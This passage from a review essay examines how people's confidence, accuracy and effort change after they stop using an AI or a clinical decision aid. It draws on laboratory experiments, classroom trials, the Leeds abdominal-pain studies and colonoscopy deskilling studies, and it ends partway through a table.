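But participants believed that their partner was human, and they may respond differently to a machine. People in Sanchez's experiment did, feeling less sure when their partner was supposedly a machine. Dolan reports that these people also changed their minds in about half of the trials in which they felt unsure. If an AI leaves people less confident, they may therefore also be more willing to give up a correct answer when someone disagrees with them.

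Research before the Birkbeck work had also found that partners become more alike in confidence. Fusaroli and colleagues (2012) studied pairs who talked through their decisions. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, these pairs rarely used numbers to express confidence and instead said things like "that was a wild guess". Over time, partners expressed confidence in more similar ways, and pairs whose expressions became more alike gained more accuracy from working together.

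Bang and colleagues (2017) had people report confidence as numbers and found that partners' average confidence was more similar when they worked together than when they worked alone, even if one was more accurate than the other. This helps when partners are about equally accurate, because their opinions then get the weight they deserve. When one is much more accurate, similar confidence obscures which partner to believe. The same problem arises when a person who is right 64% of the time works with an AI that is right 80% of the time.

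Pescetelli and Yeung (2022) came closest to the design that Li and colleagues later used with an AI. Their participants saw each other's decisions and confidence but didn't have to agree on anything. Their confidence still became more similar, and the effect could persist when they worked alone afterwards.

Two people may also be similar in confidence by coincidence, or because everyone who does the task drifts in the same direction. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* reports a comparison of real pairs with randomly matched ones, which showed that chance pairing could not explain the similarity. Li and colleagues could not have made this comparison, because all of their participants had the same AI. In both studies in the interpersonal alignment paper, people were also more confident and faster with a confident partner than with an unsure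 one, but no more accurate.

### Do people feel surer or only say so?

Someone who reports higher confidence may feel surer or may just be using the scale differently. Suppose a team always adopts its more confident member's answer, and your partner says "95%" every time. If you honestly say "80%", the team will use your partner's answer, so you have a reason to say "96%" even when you are no surer. The peer arrangement in the income experiment had the same rule.

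Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, looked for a sign of confidence other than what people reported. Their 88 participants (29 in one experiment and 59 in another) made visual judgements with two simulated partners, one overconfident and one underconfident. On a third of the trials, participants could take a second, easier look before making their final choice. The only drawback was the extra time, so people who really felt surer should have taken the second look less often.

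When participants got no feedback and made no joint decisions, they matched their partner's confidence and also changed how often they took the second look, so their private confidence had apparently changed. When they got feedback on every trial and the more confident answer counted for both partners, they still matched their partner's ratings but took the second look as often as before, so they seem to have adjusted only the confidence they reported.

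This makes it more plausible that people in the income experiment who got no feedback really felt more confident. Their alignment also persisted most clearly, and after the AI was gone they had no joint decision to influence. But they might have got used to using a particular part of the slider. An option like the second look would have helped rule this out. Friedemann and colleagues mixed these trials with trials where people saw their partner's answers, so their experiments don't show whether private confidence stays changed after a partner leaves.

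### Imitation or learning?

Li and colleagues think people imitate the AI's confidence, deliberately or not, much as they pick up other behaviour from those around them. They point to the idea that people apply social habits to computers without thinking. Imitation would explain why people who only watched the AI seem to have aligned with it as much as people who worked with it.

People may also learn from a partner's confidence. Someone who has no feedback doesn't know how hard a task is, and a partner who is usually 90% sure suggests that it is fairly easy. The Birkbeck researchers modelled confidence in roughly this way, combining signals from a person's own performance with signals from other people's confidence. For example, if a man's own experience suggests 70% and he gives a quarter of the weight to a partner's 90%, he would arrive at 75%. He would still believe the task was fairly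 easy after the partner had left, so his confidence would stay above 70%.

Learning explains the effect of feedback better than imitation does. People who are told after each answer whether it was right can judge their own accuracy much better from that feedback than from a partner's confidence, so the partner's confidence should have little influence on them. This fits both the weaker alignment in the income experiment and the unchanged private confidence in Friedemann's experiment.

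If people learn sensibly, an AI's confidence should affect their estimate of their own chance of being right less when the AI is much better than they are. When a chess program is 95% sure of a move, a beginner learns very little about their own chance of finding it. The AI in the income experiment was right far more often than its users, so its confidence was a poor guide to how well they would do alone. People without feedback may not have realised this. An experiment could test whether people are learning how hard the task is or imitating the AI by telling some participants that the AI was much more accurate than people and others that it was about as accurate. If people are learning, the first group should align their confidence with the AI's less than the second group does, whereas imitation gives no obvious reason for this difference.

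### Confidence after other kinds of AI help

Most AI systems help people without displaying a percentage, but users may still become more confident, for example by taking credit for the AI's work.

The two best comparisons with people who had no AI found no clear lasting effect of this kind. In one, a planning experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, any effect of the AI's plans on self-confidence did not carry over to the last event.

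*Designing Against Deskilling* describes a larger experiment, in which 704 people practised arithmetic with fractions and then took a test without AI. One group practised without AI. The other four had an assistant based on a language model, which explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only if asked.

The researchers tested two ways to discourage people from asking for complete answers and missing out on practice. Between exercises, some participants saw a message about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skills, with a prompt to reflect on whether they understood the method. Some could earn points for working independently: 10 for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had used an intermediate result, and 1 if they had requested the whole solution. The four AI groups had the message, the points, both or neither.

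The message cut the odds of asking for a complete answer by about half (odds ratio 0.47), so someone who would otherwise have asked 50% of the time would ask about 32% of the time. It also raised the odds of answering a test question correctly by 51%, which would turn a 50% chance into about 60%. The researchers found no evidence that the points affected either outcome.

But the groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted their own test scores. On average, people who had practised without AI underestimated their score by 0.40 questions more than those who had used the assistant with neither the message nor the points, or about 7 percentage points on a six-question test. Because even a difference that large was not significant, the comparison could easily have missed one the size of the lasting change in the income experiment, roughly estimated at one and a half points.

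The result also doesn't contradict confidence alignment, because the assistant mainly explained arithmetic and the experiment did not vary how confident it seemed. It does make it less likely that a short period of practice with AI leaves people greatly overestimating what they can do alone. Earlier research cited in the paper gave more cause for concern, because learners who practised with support overestimated how well they understood material they would later have to handle without it.

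### How long the effect lasts

All of the AI experiments measured confidence very soon after people had used the AI:

| Research | What people had before | Measure of confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | An AI that displayed its confidence | 40 predictions alone, in the same session of about 30 minutes |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Plans written by an AI | A rating before the next task |
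| *Designing Against Deskilling* | An AI assistant for arithmetic | A prediction of the score on the test after practice |
| Birkbeck | A partner they believed was human | Ratings of judgements made alone, soon after working with the partner |
| Cheng and colleagues | An overconfident person | Self-assessments up to several days later |

If the stages of the income experiment were about equally long, the final one lasted ten minutes or less. In the Birkbeck experiments, people switched many times between working alone and working with the partner, according to Science Focus' *A seriously weird study just proved confidence is contagious*. Each new round with the partner could renew the effect before it had time to fade. The Birkbeck researchers say they don't yet know how long such changes last.

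The only sign of an effect lasting for days comes from research on whether overconfidence spreads between people. *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, by Cheng, Anderson and colleagues, reports six such studies. In the laboratory, strangers worked in randomly assigned pairs and became more alike in how much they overestimated their own rank. According to The Swaddle's *Arrogance Is Contagious, Study Finds*, the effect of meeting an overconfident person lasted for days and spread to how people judged themselves in other areas.

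This makes a lasting effect of AI more plausible, but Cheng and colleagues measured how people thought they compared with others at a task, not how confident they were in a particular decision. Someone may think they are better than most people and still be unsure of most of their answers. People may also copy a colleague's self-assurance because it seems to be the norm in their group, and they have less reason to copy the confidence of software that displays "80%" next to a prediction.

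## Do judgement and effort change after an AI is removed, and do people notice?

In the income experiment, people became slightly more confident while their accuracy stayed about the same. In other experiments, people kept making an AI's mistakes after they stopped working with it, and in some tasks they solved fewer problems or skipped more of them. People who notice such a change can slow down or ask for help, but researchers have mostly asked participants about the AI rather than about themselves.

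### Keeping an AI's mistakes

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) was the first study to show that people can keep making an AI's mistakes after it is removed. Participants looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. For half of the participants, a patient had the disease if more than half of the cells were dark, and the rest had the opposite rule. People could see the difference even when the split was 60 to 40, and those who worked alone rarely made mistakes.

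In an experiment, 199 people classified pictures as "positive" or "negative", either alone or with suggestions from a fictitious AI. The AI labelled 50 of 60 pictures correctly, but it called all ten pictures with 40% dark cells positive when the correct answer was negative. People with the AI got 35% of these ten pictures wrong, compared with 6% for people working alone. Both groups then classified 25 more pictures without help. Those who had used the AI still got 18% of the 40%-dark pictures wrong, compared with 5% for the others.

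In another experiment, with 197 people, the error rate fell only slightly, from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. Vicente and Matute had also expected people who did the task alone first to resist the AI's bad advice later. Instead, these people followed it on a task they had just shown they could do, and their error rate on the 40%-dark pictures rose from 7% to 37% once the AI was on.

The mistakes may have continued because people needed time to start paying attention again, or because they had learned a new rule from the AI. If attention were the problem, errors should have declined as people got used to working alone. In the experiment with 197 people, errors did not decline significantly between the first and second halves of the unaided stage, which favours the second explanation.

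Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the experiment with 86 medical students, half of them randomly assigned to use the AI. Everyone classified 60 pictures in the first phase and 25 in the second, when nobody had the AI. Nobody learned whether their answers were right. The second phase also included five pictures that were exactly half dark and half light, which the rule could not classify.

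| Pictures | Phase | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% dark cells (AI always wrong): errors | With the AI | 35% | 1% |
| 40% dark cells: errors | After the AI | 26% | 1% |
| All others with a right answer: errors | With the AI | 0% | 1% |
| All others with a right answer: errors | After the AI | 0% | 2% |
| Half dark, half light: chose the label the AI had wrongly given | After the AI | 76% | 39% |

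The students who had used the AI did slightly better than the control group on the pictures the AI had labelled correctly, and much worse on the ones it had labelled wrongly. In the second phase, 20 pictures had a right answer. The students who had used the AI got about 18.7 of these right on average, and the control group got about 19.7.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a single change could explain both results. The AI's labels fit a rule that a picture is positive if more than about 35% of its cells are dark. Someone who picked up this rule would call both the 40%-dark and the 50%-dark pictures positive. They would also find the 60%-dark pictures easier, because 60% is further from 35% than from 50%. But the 30%-dark pictures should become harder, because they are close to the new cutoff.

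Vicente and Matute's experiment with 197 people provides a rough check. People who had just lost the AI got 5% of the 30%-dark pictures and 1% of the 60%-dark pictures wrong, compared with 0% and 4% for people who had not yet used it. These differences are small, and the two groups were at different stages of the experiment, but both differences are in the direction that a shifted borderline would produce. The slight improvement on the 60%-dark pictures may therefore be a side effect of the same wrong rule rather than a separate benefit.

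Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also warn that the significance tests in the medical student study treated every answer as independent, although each student gave many. This casts doubt on the two-point improvement but matters less for the 25-point increase in errors. Even if all of those errors came from about 11 students who got every 40%-dark picture wrong, all 11 would be unlikely to end up in the AI group by chance.

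These students had learned the rule only minutes before, so they had much less to rely on than practising clinicians do. The unaided phase also came straight after the AI phase. Vicente and Matute write that an AI's bias can affect people "in the long term", but their experiments can't show that.

### Learning a bias from an AI and from people

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked whether people pick up a bias more readily from an AI than from other people. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. An earlier group had called 53% of the sets sad, and a neural network trained on that group's answers exaggerated this bias, calling 65% sad.

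New participants showed almost no bias at the start, calling 49.9% of the sets sad. For each of the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the AI's and could then change their own. Their initial answers became steadily more biased, although they gave each one before seeing the AI's answer for that set.

Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's showed no significant change. This could be because those people were less biased than the AI, calling about 55% of the sets sad, or because participants took an AI more seriously. To separate these explanations, Glickman and Sharot told some participants that the AI's answers came from a person and others that a person's answers came from an AI.

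| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Called sad, first block | Called sad, last block | Changed their answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| People | Person | No significant change | No significant change | 11% |

The label strongly affected whether people changed their minds on the spot. The gradual shift in their first answers depended on both the label and the source's answers, and was largest when a more biased source was also labelled as an AI. People can therefore learn a bias from an AI they believe is human, but they learn it faster if they know it is an AI.

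Working with an AI can improve people's own judgement. In a task where people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, working with a perfectly accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. They gave these estimates before they saw the algorithm's.

The AI was still present in the face and dot experiments, so they don't show what happens after it is removed. A third experiment comes closer. People chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, then chose again after looking at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, most of which showed white men. The share of choices going to white men rose from 32% to 38%. In a group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the share was 28% before and 27% after. Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to establish how long such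 effects last.

### Solving less and giving up sooner

In these experiments, people could answer almost as quickly without the AI as with it. Fraction problems take more work, so losing an AI might also affect whether people try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants 12 fraction problems. Some worked alone, while others had GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone got the same three test problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

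The people who had lost the AI solved 57% of the test problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

But the two groups were no longer comparable by then. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with the AI, who could ask it for the answers to the practice problems. If the groups were equally able at the start, about 44 of the 185 people left in the AI group would have been excluded had they worked alone.

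In the extreme case where those 44 people solved none of the test problems, the other 141 must have solved about 75%, as good as the control group. The exclusions would then account for the whole gap. If the 44 people solved 30%, about half of the gap would remain.

Liu and colleagues saw this problem and ran a larger experiment that avoided it. Everyone solved three easy problems alone before anyone used the AI, and the researchers excluded people based only on those results and an attention check. They excluded about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group, leaving 585 people. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen and disappeared before the test.

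The gap was much smaller this time. People who had lost the AI solved 71% of the test problems, compared with 77% for the control group (p = .019). On a three-problem test, that is about one fewer problem solved for every five or six people. They also skipped 10% of the problems, compared with 7% for the control group, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .24).

Even this comparison was not entirely fair. The instructions encouraged the control group, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper. One of the three test problems had also appeared during practice, so some people in the control group may have had the worked answer in front of them.

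### Asking for the answer

The AI group's lower score came mainly from people who said they had used it to get answers directly:

| How people used the AI | People | Solved on the test | Skipped on the test | Change in share solved since the first three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
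| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, but people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this comparison can't establish that asking for answers causes the harm. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between these groups on the first three problems, which suggests that they started out about equally skilled. However, people who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher on the test than the control group, even though both had practised without help. Those who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated in some way that three easy problems did not reveal. People who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated.

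The scores of people who asked for answers could have dropped 11 points even if they hadn't forgotten how to do fractions. The test included harder problems than the first three, and the control group kept up its score after working through 11 problems in between. People who had the AI do those problems missed a chance to improve, which is a real disadvantage but different from losing a skill.

The differences were larger in a third experiment, which used reading comprehension questions. The 85 people who had lost the AI answered 76% of the test questions correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for the 83 people in the control group. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. This result makes a loss of effort more plausible than the fraction experiments alone do.

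Skipping is ambiguous, because a person may skip a problem when they doubt they can solve it or when it now seems like too much trouble. Liu and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, in which an AI that answers in seconds makes ordinary work feel slow. They also suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. Confidence ratings before each test problem could have helped separate these explanations, but Liu and colleagues asked people only how they had used the AI.

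### School mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested AI help in classrooms. The trial ran in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some classes practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot, some with GPT Tutor, a version with safeguards meant to protect learning, and some with neither. Minutes later, all the students took an exam on similar problems without AI.

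In a study by Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base raised practice scores by 13.7 points out of 100 and GPT Tutor raised them by 36.1. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 5.4 points (about 17%) lower than the control group, while those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the control group. The researchers suggested that students had tried to use the AI as a "crutch".

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2026 and found that the 5.4-point loss is much less certain than it first appeared. The trial assigned 44 whole classes rather than individual students, so the number of classes matters more than the number of students. Six of the 13 GPT Base classes also had teachers with no class in either of the other groups, which makes it hard to separate the AI's effect from the teacher's.

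With methods suited to so few classes, the p value for the loss rose from .02 to .11. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 1.5. Without the adjustment for differences between teachers, the estimated loss shrank to 2 points. GPT Base may still have harmed learning, but the trial is weaker evidence of this than the 17% figure suggests. The gains during practice held up under every test.

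Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where the study's lead researcher works, reported that students who had used AI, even the high achievers, were "overly optimistic" about their learning. How wrong they were depends partly on the disputed exam result. If GPT Base did no harm, students who thought they had learned as much as usual were right. The estimate for GPT Tutor is more precise and rules out an exam gain of more than about 3 points, so a student who took the 36-point improvement during practice as a measure of their learning would have been badly mistaken.

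### Does feedback help?

The medical students in the tissue experiment never found out which of their answers were wrong, so they had little chance to unlearn the AI's rule. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) compared kinds of AI support for 289 medical students in another simulated diagnosis task. Some cases depended on a sign that nobody had told the students about. One group saw the AI's advice, another saw the advice and the AI's confidence in it, and a third learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. Afterwards, the students diagnosed 70 cases alone.

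| Cases diagnosed alone | Advice | Advice and confidence | Advice and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sign (30 cases) | 48% | 46% | 56% |
| Known signs (40 cases) | 78% | 80% | 74% |
| All cases | 65% | 66% | 66% |

Cabitza and Vicente took the higher score on the hidden-sign cases as evidence that students had learned something from the feedback. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data from these three groups and confirmed that the difference was significant, but noticed that "positive" was the right answer to all 30 hidden-sign cases. A student who said "positive" more often would have scored higher on these cases without having learned the sign.

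The other rows give some reason to suspect this. The students who got feedback did slightly worse on the cases with known signs, and their overall accuracy was almost the same as everyone else's. They may have learned to recognise the hidden sign, become readier to say "positive", or both. The researchers also assigned students to groups by month of birth rather than at random, which is probably harmless but doesn't rule out other differences between the groups. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the kind of support affects people's later decisions, but weak evidence that feedback improves them.

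### What people notice about themselves

People often notice that an AI makes mistakes. In Vicente and Matute's experiment with 197 people, 81% said they had detected errors in the AI's advice. Even so, the group that had used the AI first got a third of the 40%-dark pictures wrong when they later worked without it. Warning people that an AI can be wrong may therefore not be enough to undo what they have learned from it, because to correct themselves they would have to notice that they had adopted its mistake.

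The medical students' answers suggest that many did not notice a change in their judgement. Students who made more errors after losing the AI tended to rate it as more helpful (a correlation of 0.63) and more accurate (0.61). Someone who knew that the AI had taught them a wrong rule would be unlikely to call it accurate. This evidence is indirect, because the five questions that Vicente and colleagues list are all about the AI, not the students' own performance.

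Vicente and Matute asked people about their own performance and report that participants in their first experiment thought they had done fairly well. They were right, since they got about 96% of all the pictures correct even with the AI's bad advice. But that experiment ended while the AI was still on, so the answers don't show how people judged their work after losing it.

Glickman and Sharot asked people how much each algorithm in the dot experiment had influenced them. People said the accurate algorithm had more influence than the biased one, although both had changed their judgements by about the same amount. They may have found it more flattering to credit the accurate one. Small changes in oneself are also hard to notice, and the biased algorithm shifted people's own estimates by only about 2 points, although it overestimated the share of dots moving right by 25. People also rated their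 confidence in each estimate, but only before and while working with the algorithms, so the ratings can't show whether their confidence was still justified afterwards.

The best direct evidence on self-assessment is mixed. The Turkish students were too optimistic about what they had learned, but in *Designing Against Deskilling*, people who practised fractions with an AI did slightly better on the final test than they had predicted. The Turkish students may have judged themselves by their much higher practice scores, while the people in the fractions experiment knew they were about to work alone and had a specific test to predict. The two groups also differed in age, the kind of AI they used and the questions they answered, any of which could explain the difference.

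None of the reported results on inherited errors show how sure people were of each answer they gave alone, so we cannot tell whether the medical students were confidently wrong about the 40%-dark pictures or sensed that something was off. Average confidence would not be enough to tell either. Suppose the students had been 95% sure of every answer. They were right about 93.5% of the time across the 20 pictures with a right answer, so they would look almost perfectly calibrated. But they were right only 74% of the time on the five 40%-dark pictures, where they would have been overconfident by 21 points. The ECE would not reveal this, because all 20 answers would fall into the same confidence band. Researchers would have to compare confidence on the cases the AI got wrong with confidence on all the others.

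## What happens in hospitals when a decision aid is withdrawn?

When hospitals withdrew a decision aid, its benefit disappeared in some and partly lasted in others. In one much-discussed study, doctors found less without the aid than they had before it arrived. Doctors have years of practice, and a hospital may use an aid for months before withdrawing it, whereas the people who kept making an AI's mistakes in the tissue experiments had learned their task only minutes earlier. These hospital studies, like most field studies, rarely measured confidence.

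### The Leeds abdominal-pain trials

In the early 1970s, F. T. de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds developed a computer program for diagnosing sudden abdominal pain. It used Bayes' rule to compare a patient's symptoms with those of earlier patients. Early diagnosis of appendicitis was especially important because an inflamed appendix can burst. In 1974, the team reported that the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4% during their trial and rose again after it ended.

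Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues (1975), in *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tried a simpler version of the computer aid with doctors who had not used the first one. Over the first five months, the accuracy of "unaided" clinicians rose from 73% to 84%. When the researchers withdrew the computer's feedback, accuracy fell back towards its earlier level.

The 84% refers to the doctors' own diagnoses, not the computer's, even though the pattern looks like dependence on a machine. Their judgement improved while the system was in use and the improvement then faded, which is different from deskilling.

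The doctors also had more than a computer. They filled in a structured form, which prompted them to ask every patient the same questions, and some found out how well they were doing. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tried to separate these influences in a trial with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients at eight centres. At four of the centres, they gave groups of doctors different combinations of support:

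| Support | Correct initial diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 45.7% |
| Forms | 56.7% |
| Forms and computer | 64.8% |
| Forms, computer and feedback on performance | 68% or more at every hospital |

The forms alone account for about half of the improvement. Some of the overall gain also came from doctors giving a diagnosis more often. Across all the centres, the share of patients who got no diagnosis from the first doctor fell from 14% to 2%, and Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error. They thought it would be "facile" to credit the computer with everything, because the whole package had encouraged inexperienced doctors to work more carefully.

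In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals and found it less accurate than the doctors. It was right in 48% to 59% of cases, and an amended version in 56% to 62%, while the doctors were right in 65%. In a review the same year, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Sutton, 1989), he attributed much of the benefit to structured data collection and some to feedback from audits.

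Sutton's figures don't prove that the advice was useless, because a less accurate adviser can still help a doctor if it makes different mistakes. But de Dombal's own later work suggests that doctors could do without it. In *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (1991), de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam compared kinds of support in 12,506 patients. Forms combined with a computer teaching package worked at least as well as forms combined with live advice on each patient.

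A hospital that switched off the computer but kept the forms and the feedback might therefore have lost much less than the Leeds doctors did. Staff turnover may also have contributed to their decline. Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter (1992), in *How does computer-aided diagnosis improve the management of acute abdominal pain?*, traced most of the benefit at one hospital to junior doctors in the emergency department, who got better at recognising early that a patient's pain had no specific cause. Junior doctors change posts often, and some working after a trial may never have used the system.

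Hospitals also drop decision aids without any research plan. Seven health districts in north-west England tried computer-aided diagnosis of abdominal pain in 1987, but only two still used it routinely after 12 months (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993, *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*).

Losing feedback matters for confidence as well as accuracy. A doctor who learns how her diagnoses turned out can tell roughly how often she is right. If the feedback stops and her accuracy slips from 84% to 75%, she can't easily notice and may still believe she is right 84% of the time. The Leeds figures can't show whether this happened, because they cover diagnoses and operations but not the doctors' confidence.

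### Prompts against unnecessary tests

The Leeds researchers mostly compared one period with another, so other changes in the hospitals could have affected the results. *Reducing care overuse in older patients using professional norms and accountability* (2024) reports a more recent American trial that had a control group throughout. The researchers randomly assigned 60 practices, with 371 primary care clinicians, to two groups for 18 months. Both groups had brief training on unnecessary care, and one group also saw software prompts during patient visits.

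I.M. Matters' *Decision support intervention for clinicians helped decrease low-value care* (2024) describes prompts that emphasised possible harms, conveyed what colleagues considered normal and made clinicians feel accountable for their choices. The prompts targeted three habits: testing men aged 76 and over for prostate cancer, testing the urine of women aged 65 and over for no specific reason, and giving blood-sugar-lowering drugs to diabetic patients aged 75 and over whose blood sugar was already well controlled.

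Lucia Petito of Northwestern University and colleagues then followed the clinicians for 12 months after the prompts ended. According to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025), prostate testing increased among clinicians who had lost the prompts but not in the control group. Urine testing stayed lower in the prompted group. Overtreatment of diabetes was slightly less common in the prompted group when the prompts stopped, but the two groups were indistinguishable a year later.

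The prompts seem to have worked as reminders, and without them some clinicians went back to ordering prostate tests. The rise in testing can't be a loss of skill, because doctors don't forget how to leave out a test. It is less clear why the reduction in urine testing lasted. Perhaps practices had changed a routine that also involved nurses, whereas each prostate test remained a separate decision, often made with a patient who wanted the test. The diabetes result is the least informative because the difference was small to begin with.

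Petito and colleagues recommend leaving such prompts on, or showing them less often to limit alert fatigue. Their results also show that one withdrawal can have different effects on different decisions by the same people. A study of a single outcome could have concluded that the benefit lasts or that it disappears, depending on which outcome it measured.

Between 2016 and spring 2019, a vendor of medical records software secretly included a decision-support function designed to promote extended-release opioids. In *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, Li and Zhou (2025) found that doctors with this software prescribed more opioids than a control group while the function was active, and remained more likely to prescribe them after it was removed.

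The doctors may have adopted the software's criteria for when opioids are appropriate. But some of the lasting difference could arise because patients who have started long-term opioid treatment often continue it, whatever their doctor's software displays. Separate figures for patients who had never taken opioids would help to distinguish these explanations.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that doctors can perform worse after a decision aid is withdrawn than they did before they had it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with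 higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

In November and December 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the live video. They were part of a larger trial in which the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues later used the centres' records to compare colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the "off" days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

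The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was almost unchanged at 0.06 per colonoscopy. This is somewhat reassuring for patients, but these growths were too rare for the study to rule out a meaningful change.

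Budzyń and colleagues suggest that constant support had made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. They did not measure any of these effects, or the doctors' confidence. Their data came from medical records, which do not include doctors' estimates of how likely they were to have missed something.

### Had the doctors changed, or the patients?

Another possible explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which gave the centres room to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Patients who would otherwise have waited longer may have had symptoms that were less worrying.

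Budzyń and colleagues argue that the change in patients makes the drop more striking, because the later group included more men and more sedated patients, which would both usually raise detection. Their data support this for men, in whom doctors found adenomas more often than in women, but sedation made almost no difference (25.9% with it and 25.1% without). Detection varied most with age, from 14.8% among patients under 60 to 35.6% among those 60 and over, and the later patients were slightly younger.

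After the researchers adjusted for patients' sex, age group (over or under 60) and differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before, so those factors don't explain the drop. But the researchers couldn't adjust for differences that nobody had recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

The colonoscopies done with AI are another check. In an earlier randomised trial, the same AI had raised detection by about a fifth. If it helped that much in Poland, and neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, detection with AI should have been about 34%. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months before.

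A change in the patients would explain this result, because it would lower detection both with and without AI. But doctors who had become less attentive could also have found less in both cases, and the AI may help less in ordinary practice than in trials. The result therefore makes a change in the patients more plausible but doesn't prove it.

Detection rates fell most where they had been highest. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Regression to the mean probably explains part of this, but it can't easily explain the overall drop, because the researchers chose the centres for their part in the larger trial, not for high detection rates.

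In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the drop but dispute its meaning, calling it "skill reallocation". If an AI reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort searching each image and more exposing every part of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes dangerous only if hospitals don't maintain the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it.

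The Polish data contain no sign of a compensating improvement, although moving doctors' effort elsewhere would be a reasonable way to run a department. Budzyń and colleagues had no records of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy also fell slightly. To establish that the doctors had moved their effort elsewhere, researchers would have to show what they had got better at.

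In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that doctors who use AI start looking for its marks instead of for polyps. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was helping. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that only rigorous trials could establish whether the effect is real. Sánchez's review found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

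### Later colonoscopy studies

The Polish doctors had the AI on some days and not on others, so the study measured how they worked without it during a period of regular use. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which the AI was withdrawn completely. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after use of the AI. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it doesn't require a laboratory report.

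| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
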